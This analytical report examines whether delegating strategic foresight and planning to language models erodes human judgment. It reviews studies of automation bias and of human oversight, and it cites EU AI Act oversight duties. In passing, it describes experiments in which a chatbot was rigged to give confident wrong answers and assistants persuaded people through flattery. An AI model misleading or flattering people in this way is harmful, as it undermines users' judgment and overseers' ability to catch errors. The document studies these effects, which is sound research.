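The answers about risk are hard to interpret because "depends on context" is true of almost any technology, and the quarter who expected a high risk may not have been thinking of lost skill. When the experts described their concerns about AI, the most common was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output, at 30 percent. A category that combined over-reliance, data security and unclear ownership accounted for 10 percent.

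A later article, the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), reports that several practitioners warned of a "deskilling effect", which it describes as the temptation to outsource judgment to algorithms. Outsourcing judgment could cause a loss of skill, but it isn't evidence that one has happened. Foresight experts might notice a decline before researchers do because they see their colleagues at work, but they also have a financial interest in the belief that foresight takes human skill.

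The white paper nevertheless recommends that practitioners move beyond simple uses of AI and eventually integrate it into the entire process, while preserving human expertise. It proposes AI training and small experiments as steps toward this. It does not propose that teams occasionally work without AI, which would show whether they had kept their expertise.

### What knowledge workers report about their own thinking

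*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, covers a wider range of workers. The researchers surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly three-quarters of them under 35. Participants described 936 real tasks and, for each one, said whether they had thought critically and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. They reported thinking critically in 59 percent of the tasks.

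People who were more confident that the AI could do a particular task were less likely to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, for example a chance of about 43 percent instead of 60 percent. People who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report it, with about 30 percent higher odds per point. General trust in AI had no detectable association with reported critical thinking, so the survey doesn't support the broad claim that people who trust AI think less.

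The correlation also doesn't show that anyone's thinking got worse. Suppose a planner asks a model to correct the grammar in a memo and to estimate how many farmers would sell their water rights in a drought. She is confident about the grammar and accepts the corrections, but she is less confident about the estimate, so she checks it. Her answers would fit the correlation, even though she has the same judgment in both tasks and is using it sensibly. Many participants gave reasons like this, and 55 of them mentioned that a task was trivial.

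Checking a model's work less could also make people more confident in it, because someone who never checks finds no mistakes. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis "does not establish causation", and they had no earlier measurements that could reveal a decline.

Self-reports are also hard to interpret because participants in the study by Lee and colleagues sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into critical thinking. They mostly rated the mental work as easier with AI, from 55 percent of ratings for evaluating ideas to 79 percent for understanding and organizing them. But people can save effort without losing a skill, and someone who reads a draft closely and changes nothing may have thought hard about it.

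Some news coverage went further than the survey, which did not measure atrophy. Berger's *Fortune* article *AI might already be warping our brains* (2025) presented the words "atrophied and unprepared" as the study's warning about people's judgment. Those words come from the study's introduction, where Lee and colleagues paraphrase a 1983 paper on automation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

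The participants' explanations are more useful to an organization than the correlation. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time for critical thinking. One was a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job. This fits the theory that hurried managers use AI as a shortcut, though it doesn't show that their practical wisdom declined. Eleven thought critical thinking wasn't part of their job, including a marketing writer who left the checking to another part of the team. Only 13 mentioned wanting to improve their skills. One, a programmer, made sure he understood ChatGPT's solution so that he could do the work himself next time.

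### Who interprets scenarios that a model wrote

Several organizations have described how they divide foresight work with language models. In every account, people still do at least some of the interpreting, but none reports testing participants' judgment without AI. There is also little published research. Chermack and colleagues, who edited a 2026 journal issue on scenario planning, write that several papers on AI did not pass review.

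People can keep less of the thinking than their account of the process suggests. In the OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, from December 2023, two staff members describe preparing for strategy meetings with only minutes to spare. They mapped their organization's partners and surroundings themselves, then had a model write four scenarios. Their rule was "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you". Yet they asked the model for the most surprising and important changes that could disrupt the strategy, and later for opportunities, threats and ways the organization's activities might have to change. At the water utility, similar requests would leave the model to choose the critical uncertainties and do much of the interpretation. The staff members corrected and added to the model's lists, and they wrote their guide for experienced futurists, who are better able to do that. They also thought scenarios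 written by people had a unique value where creating them encourages reflection.

UNSW Business School's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* describes a method in which AI drafts scenarios and managers decide what to do about them. Australian researchers George Shinkle, Patrick Sharry and Chirag Gujarati developed it through action research, trying the method, observing the results and revising it over seven executive MBA courses and more than a dozen consulting sessions. Managers first test whether the AI's scenarios make sense for the organization and adjust their time horizon, complexity or tone. They then score each scenario from 1 to 5 on its probability, its effect on the current business, its urgency and how much it would disrupt the strategy. Finally, they weigh the total against the risk they can bear and are willing to take, and choose a response ranging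 from "ignore" to "priority action".

Shinkle argues that the advantage now goes to people who can interpret scenarios, since anyone can generate them. He describes a manufacturer whose executives invested in local suppliers after AI rewrote a bland supply-chain scenario to include a year-long blockade. If that account is right, a scenario the executives did not write changed their decision, as reading scenarios changed some recommendations in the freight workshops. But it doesn't show that they became better at interpreting later scenarios. The researchers report improvements to their method but no measure of what managers learned.

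In a pilot project, an Australian state government used its experts mainly to validate the output. *Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, by Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, reports that the project improved scenario generation and data processing but still needed human expertise for validation and oversight. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from the Queensland University of Technology, puts the savings at 60 to 70 percent of staff hours and about 60 percent of the cost. The team also produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four.

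Those figures imply that people spend much less time on each scenario. If four scenarios used to take 1,000 staff hours and eight now take 300 to 400, the time per scenario fell from 250 hours to about 38 to 50. The published results cover efficiency and don't show whether staff used the saved time to test strategies or do other work.

### Workshops that keep people involved as authors

A Swedish workshop gave participants more control over the content. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues worked with ten managers from a municipal company that was planning its future recycling system. The managers first discussed two scenarios that the researchers had created with ChatGPT 3.5. Two groups then designed their own scenarios by choosing a direction for each of seven themes, such as energy supply and product design. Each theme had two or three directions, which allowed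 288 combinations. Each group named its scenario, and a facilitator turned the choices into prompts.

The managers listened to a presentation while ChatGPT wrote the drafts, so they did not work out how the chosen trends would fit together. They did interpret and help revise the drafts, and they discussed what the company should do. In one case, some managers had considered a trend bad but ChatGPT treated it as good news, which started a discussion. This resembles asking a model for objections, except that the disagreement arose by accident.

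Persson and colleagues, unusually, checked what participants remembered. Six of the ten answered a survey in the following weeks, and five of the six agreed that creating a scenario had given them a sense of ownership. One respondent remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios. The other five gave usable ratings of their memory, 3.8 out of 5 for their own group's scenario and 3.4 for the others. Research on the generation effect predicts a difference in this direction, but this one is far too small to be conclusive with five people.

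Feeling ownership of a scenario is also different from learning from it, and could make people cling to it. The survey gave little sign of that, since only half of the respondents thought a scenario they had helped create captured the future best. Persson and colleagues recommend that later studies test people's ability to think about the future before and after such workshops.

FutureSlam, a workshop format from Germany, has participants do more of the writing. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why organizations need to experience the future*, groups first develop scenarios on their own. An AI agent then creates scenarios from the same trends, and participants compare the two sets. Performers also turn the scenarios into improvised theater. The article attributes much of the learning to the differences between the human and AI versions. About 30 people tried the method in Stuttgart,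 and participants report new perspectives and a better understanding of foresight. These reports are encouraging, but because the event combines drafting, comparison and theater, even a proper test of the participants could not show which part had helped.

### Planning at US Forces Japan

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, reports that the command used language models, including Claude Sonnet, in its actual campaign planning. He describes an arrangement in which people learned from drafts they had not written. Military planning differs from scenario work, but it poses a similar problem of judgment under uncertainty.

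The planners asked the models to define the command's roles, missions and functions. Each answer was orderly and defensible, but each favored one role at the expense of another. The planners examined where the answers failed and concluded from this that no single account would fit. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions, and the commander did.

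Wack's team at Shell also learned from scenarios that failed, but the team had written those scenarios itself. Denzel's account suggests that people may not need to write the failed version themselves, as long as they have to find out why it fails. The planners could do this because they knew the command's work well. A recruit who had only seen a model's plans might find all of them convincing. Denzel reports no test of what the planners learned, so his account is one experienced planner's view of his own team's work.

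Denzel also warns that the arrangement can break down. Before AI, producing a coherent plan took so much work that planners had to dwell on difficult issues. Now a staff can produce a plausible plan immediately and brief it before anyone has decided which goals matter most. He has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision. He wants planners to show the commander where each AI-made proposal fails, so that there is at least a record that someone checked it.

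### Whether full delegation has become more common

Surveys from 2026 suggest that companies are using more AI, but they don't measure how many let it do all their foresight. Boston Consulting Group's *The Corporate Strategy Function in an AI-First World* (2026) reports that strategy executives expect either meaningful benefits or automation across all their activities within two years. This groups benefits such as a faster literature search with automation such as a plan that nobody on the staff wrote. These are also expectations, and the firm reporting them advises companies on AI.

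Deloitte's *2026 Global Chief Strategy Officer Survey* (2026) describes accelerating AI adoption and shorter planning cycles. Its 148 executives responded between September and November 2025, months after the foresight experts did. Shorter cycles could encourage delegation by leaving less time for each plan, but they could also give more practice to planners who still do the work themselves.

FM magazine's *Companies' financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports on a McKinsey survey in which more companies, especially large ones, were using AI agents in their operations. This does not show that they delegate foresight, since a company can have an agent process its invoices and still write its own scenarios. Full delegation of foresight has plausibly grown since mid-2025, because the models have improved so much, but none of these surveys shows that it has.

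The OECD and the World Economic Forum could measure how much foresight work practitioners delegate to models by repeating their survey with more specific questions. They could ask who chose the critical uncertainties, who wrote the first draft, and when the team last completed an exercise without a model. They would also need many more AI users than the 111 or so in the 2025 survey. If 5 percent of AI users had delegated the whole process in 2025 and the share then doubled, each survey would need about 430 AI users to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

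## Whether people can oversee plans they did not make

Most organizations that describe their use of AI in foresight leave people to review what the model wrote. Lee and colleagues, quoted in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025), observe a similar shift in knowledge work more broadly, with workers who use AI increasingly moving "from task execution to oversight". Human review protects an organization only if the reviewers can still recognize a bad plan.

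### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation leaves people the hardest work and removes the practice they need to do it. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator watches, ready to take over. Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but they now rarely run the plant. Bainbridge notes that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace.

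The problem may not appear for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge worried about later supervisors, who would never have learned to do so. At the water utility, the veteran planner might catch a mistake in the model's scenarios that the recruit, who has only edited them, would miss.

Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice alone would not solve. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is deciding well. When the two disagree, nobody has a good reason to prefer the operator's view. Bainbridge called monitoring the computer in this way "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

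*Ironies of Automation* argues from earlier research and industrial examples, and parts of it fit planning poorly. Plant operators may have only minutes to act, and Bainbridge describes some who came in up to half an hour early for their shift to get a feel for the process. Planners can spend weeks on a review. Her point about knowledge applies better to planning, and it also fits the simulator test of airline pilots, who had more trouble with thinking skills than with steering.

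### Missing failures after twenty minutes

People can become poor monitors long before they lose any skill. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people, and switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the variable one.

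When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. They were able to see the failures but had stopped looking once they had other work to do. The utility could therefore improve its reviews by freeing a planner from other duties for a week. But the experiment does not show how long such attention lasts. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display where little happened for no more than about half an hour.

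The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including those that help with medical diagnosis. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

### Accepting a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On randomly chosen problems, hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation.

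In the first experiment, people opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed a correct answer 93 percent of the time and a wrong one 80 percent of the time. Across all problems, whether or not they opened the chat, they solved 71 percent when the AI was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong, compared with 46 percent for people without AI. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of its answers were wrong.

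The 80 percent figure overstates how much judgment people gave up, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People without AI got 54 percent of the problems wrong. Those who opened the chat and saw a wrong answer got about 80 percent wrong, so the AI probably changed the outcome on about a quarter of those problems, assuming they would have done as well alone as the people without AI.

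Wharton Executive Education (2026) says these findings matter to anyone who manages people. But the problems took only a minute or two each, and the participants were not experts reviewing work in their own field. The results are therefore better evidence about a board member skimming a plan than about the utility's hydrologist checking a flow calculation.

People don't seem to slow down when an answer is wrong. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), participants were right on 67 percent of questions when the language model was right and 25 percent when it was wrong. They spent less time on the questions it got wrong, about 63 seconds compared with 71, and asked fewer follow-up questions about them. The wrong answers may have matched what participants already believed, giving them no reason to look further.

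Longer experience with a bad adviser doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants argued only for wrong answers in the first four conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with this record persuaded them 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the assistant that had been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the one that had been right 38 percent, so people had not learned which assistant to trust.

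The questions were hard (people in an earlier trial got only 47 percent of them right), so participants had little reason to defend their first answers. Planners estimating demand in 2045 are in a similar position, and they will not get feedback for decades.

### A false statement, a missing scenario and a plan that reads well

Someone who oversees the utility's plan has at least three tasks: catching false statements, noticing scenarios the plan leaves out, and rejecting a plan that reads well but recommends the wrong thing. An optimist's reply to Bainbridge, that checking is easier than making, holds for some of these tasks but not others. It holds for sudoku, where anyone can confirm a solution in a minute even if it took an hour to find.

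Oversight works best for catching false statements. Suppose the plan says that enlarging the reservoir would add 15 million cubic meters a year even if the river shrinks, when the correct figure is 5. The hydrologist can recalculate the figure from the flow records in far less time than it takes to write a plan. Showing her where it came from should help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources. But an overseer still needs the skill to spot the error, and the programmers who had learned a task with an AI assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors. An overseer also can't use existing records to refute a prediction such as "farmers will not sell their water rights before 2040".

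*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five studies with 731 people. An AI's explanations made people less likely to accept its mistakes only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

The optimist's reply mostly fails when a scenario is missing. The reviewer can't tell from the plan alone that it should have included a rate revolt. To notice, she has to list what could happen to the region and compare her list with the model's, which is a large part of what the planners did when they wrote scenarios themselves. Duke CE's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment* makes the related point that whoever decides which options are considered largely determines the outcome before anyone votes.

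She also has to be willing to say that the utility doesn't know enough to approve the plan. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied that willingness in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. In a later experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 percent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

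The model was relatively weak, and stronger models answered most of the questions correctly. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often AI is wrong, but they show how having an answer available affects people who ought to admit that they don't know. The effect persisted when the advice appeared automatically, as it would in a finished plan. However, people answering film trivia aren't responsible for any consequences, and a planner making decisions about a reservoir might be more careful.

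Rejecting a plan that reads well falls between the other two tasks. A plan may have correct figures and plausible scenarios and still favor the reservoir because it gives too little weight to a dry future. To reject it, the reviewer needs a reason to think another plan would be better, so she has to do some of the planning herself, though not all of it. The planners at US Forces Japan probably spent less time finding flaws in the AI's drafts than they would have spent writing the drafts themselves, but they knew the command's work well. A reviewer without such knowledge can judge only whether the plan is coherent, which was a poor guide in the experiment with consultants. Duke CE, an executive education provider that sells foresight training, argues that no scalable check can validate a strategic judgment before its outcome is known. This is an opinion, but nobody has yet proposed such a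 check for a plan that runs to 2045.

### When weaker review does harm

Weaker review does not always lead to worse results. Suppose that 20 of every 100 plans written by people are seriously flawed and reviewers catch 80 percent of those, so four are approved. An AI then takes over the writing, and only 5 plans in 100 are seriously flawed. The reviewers, who no longer write plans and seldom find anything wrong, now catch only 30 percent of the flawed ones. An average of 3.5 flawed plans per 100 are then approved, slightly fewer than before.

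Then conditions change. The river stops behaving as it did in the records the AI learned from, and 20 plans in 100 are flawed again. All of these numbers are invented:

| | Flawed plans per 100 | Share caught | Bad plans that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write the plans | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| AI writes them, stable conditions | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |
| AI writes them, changed conditions | 20 | 30% | 14 |
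| The same, but reviewers kept their skill | 20 | 80% | 4 |

If *F* plans are flawed and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of them, *F*(1 − *c*) slip through. Keeping the catch rate at 80 percent instead of 30 stops another 0.5*F* flawed plans, which is 2.5 in stable conditions and 10 in changed ones. Good reviewers therefore help the utility most in the years when the AI performs worst, and they will look like an unnecessary expense if they are judged on stable years. Counting failures won't reveal a decline in the reviewers' ability either, because the number of flawed plans that slip through would fall from 4 to 3.5 even as reviewers became much less able to catch them.

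Whether delegation is still worthwhile depends on how often conditions change. It would be unfair to assume that people's own plans stay as good as ever, so suppose that their flawed plans double to 40 in changed conditions and 8 slip through. If a share *q* of plans meets changed conditions, delegation does worse overall when

3.5(1 − *q*) + 14*q* > 4(1 − *q*) + 8*q*,

which is true once *q* exceeds about 8 percent. A better AI raises this threshold. If only 1 plan in 100 were flawed in stable conditions, delegation would come out ahead until changed conditions affected about 35 percent of plans. For routine budgets, eroded judgment might therefore cost an organization very little. Foresight exists for the cases in which the future stops resembling the past, so the utility should expect a higher *q* for its 2045 plan than for next year's budget.

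Whether the catch rate can recover depends partly on why it is low. If reviewers have stopped looking, a public failure elsewhere could make them careful again, and their catch rate might return to 80 percent. If they have lost the skill, or never had it, such a warning will make them anxious but no better at finding flaws. For long-range plans, the warning may also not come until after the reservoir is built.

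### A second AI as the checker

A utility that doubts its reviewers could ask another AI to review the plan. This is a good way to catch false statements, because a second model can check every figure in a long document against the records, a task a busy planner might skip.

It can help with missing scenarios too, but only as far as the two models have different blind spots. Let *s* be the share of the first model's flaws that the second also cannot see, and suppose that it catches a share *c* of the others. The number that slip through is then

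*F*[*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)].

Suppose one model reviews 20 flawed plans written by another, and catches 80 percent of the flaws that lie outside their shared blind spots. It will miss 4 of the plans if the models share no blind spots, and 12 if half the flaws fall within shared ones. Models from different companies gave strongly correlated forecasts of the stock market, so they probably share some blind spots, but nobody has measured this overlap for scenarios. An organization could estimate it by giving old planning cases to both models and counting the developments that neither mentioned.

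A checker can also be too trusting. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that audit software for security flaws show automation bias by relying too much on another tool's assurances. It also tests remedies borrowed from research on people, including making the model commit to a judgment first. The utility should therefore show the second model the river data and the original question before showing it the first model's plan.

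People still have to decide what to do when the two models disagree. One hope is that they will notice when a model is defending a false claim. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied people who judged answers with a language model's help, started from the prediction that inconsistencies between a model's knowledge and its statements would be easier to see when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues found little support for this in their own experiments. Arguing for the truth made assistants more persuasive only when participants had been very confident in their first answers. Flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion.

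Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working, and the same question applies to a second model that checks a plan. But the second model makes the human task easier. If it lists twelve omissions, a planner who knows the region can probably judge whether any of them matter much faster than she could work out what is missing herself. She could still miss an omission that the model did not list.

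### Making reviewers accountable

Recent experiments have paid people to be accurate, which resembles accountability but is not the same. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI slightly less often, 4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4, and their share of correct answers rose from 10 to 17 percent, but they said "I don't know" hardly more often. A later experiment reminded people of the stakes before every question. Those with AI then declined to answer 8 percent of questions instead of 2, while people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41 percent.

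When Shaw and Nave combined pay with immediate feedback, people who opened the chat rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers, up from 20 percent. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment cannot separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Feedback may explain most of the improvement, since feedback alone made a large difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and money alone made a smaller one for Marcoccia and colleagues. However, the tasks were too different for a firm comparison.

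None of these people had to explain their decision to anyone, so their results don't test the theory, summarized by the University of Bath, that managers exercise more judgment when they expect to justify their choices. A test would need reviewers who must defend a plan to a board. Accountability could also lead reviewers to exercise less judgment. Duke CE observes that a bad decision can hurt the career of a leader who made it personally, but is treated as the vendor's problem if an algorithm made it. A reviewer who fears blame may therefore find it safer to approve what the model recommended.

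Planners could get faster feedback if the utility planted errors in some draft plans and told reviewers the next day which errors they had missed. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. But the people in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment detected more failures when the automation's reliability varied. The utility could at least avoid deceiving reviewers or the board by telling reviewers that some drafts contain planted errors and removing those errors before the board sees the plan.

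### Judging before the AI does

Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, techniques of this kind, called cognitive forcing, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three of them failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence in a study, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

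The people who talked to Jones and colleagues' assistants had also answered every question beforehand, so answering first did not protect them when they got no feedback. It offered more protection in the data that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, collected from ten sets of decisions, such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. When people had already given the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 80 percent of the time. But they were stubborn in general, and when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 34 percent of the time. The AI in these data recommended an answer, while Jones and colleagues' assistants argued for theirs in conversation, which may be why the assistants changed more minds.

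| Experiment | Situation | Went along with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Opened the chat, AI wrong, no pay or feedback | 80% |
| Shaw and Nave | The same, with pay and feedback | 58% |
| Jones and colleagues | Answered first, assistant with a record of wrong answers, no feedback | 48% |
| Jones and colleagues | The same, with feedback | 21% |
| Berger and colleagues | Had already given the right answer, AI wrong | 20% |

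Berger and colleagues propose keeping the judgments separate. One person and the AI decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten sets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, it was 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, because people tend to find the same cases difficult. The second person rejected the AI's mistake only 47 percent of the time, which is a serious weakness in an overseer whose main purpose is to catch such mistakes.

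The method also needs people who can judge well alone. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, the method's accuracy is

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*ap*.

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and people are right 80 percent of the time, the method raises accuracy to about 93 percent. If people's accuracy has fallen to 50 percent, the method lowers the result to 70 percent. People must be right at least 75 percent of the time for the method to match the AI alone, so an organization can't use independent human judgment as a safeguard after letting that judgment decline.

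Reviewing a plan involves more than choosing between two answers. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied it more directly in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asking 214 people to review an AI's plans for writing tasks and the resulting drafts. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before deciding, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

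People who considered "what if" questions accepted flawed work most often, and people who examined assumptions accepted it least often, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a planning team that chose an exercise by how useful it felt might choose the wrong one. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people, reversed the order of the groups. It also showed people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the raw results showed them doing worse. A mistake that coded the outcome backwards could explain both reversals. Until the researchers resolve this, the experiment is weak support for either kind of question.

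Judging first also helps reviewers find missing scenarios, a benefit these experiments didn't measure. Before opening the plan, each reviewer can list five developments that could ruin it. The team can then compare the lists with the model's scenarios to find gaps. Duke CE recommends a similar exercise called a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its decision has failed badly 18 months later and writes down why. Either exercise would take the utility an afternoon. But a reviewer who knows little about the river will write a poor list, so this too works best for people who still have some foresight judgment.

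### What European law requires of overseers

Berger and colleagues mention the European Union's AI Act as one reason people must stay involved in important decisions. Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
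- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

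The article describes what overseers should be able to do, but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch or require them to practice without the system. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since the 2010 review of experiments concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. A company could meet the training requirement with a course on how the software works, even as its staff got steadily worse at the task the software performs.

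These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

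Strategic planning is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so most corporate and government foresight falls outside Article 14, which requires human oversight. A ministry that uses a language model to write scenarios for 2045 has no duty under the article, but it would if it used an AI system to assess who qualifies for benefits. A company's strategy software could also fall under Article 14 if it evaluated individual employees for promotion or dismissal.

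Water supply is on the list, but only for AI that serves as a safety component. If the utility were in the EU, it would probably need a competent overseer for an AI system that monitors water pressure to protect the network, but it would not need one for the AI that decides whether to recommend a larger reservoir.
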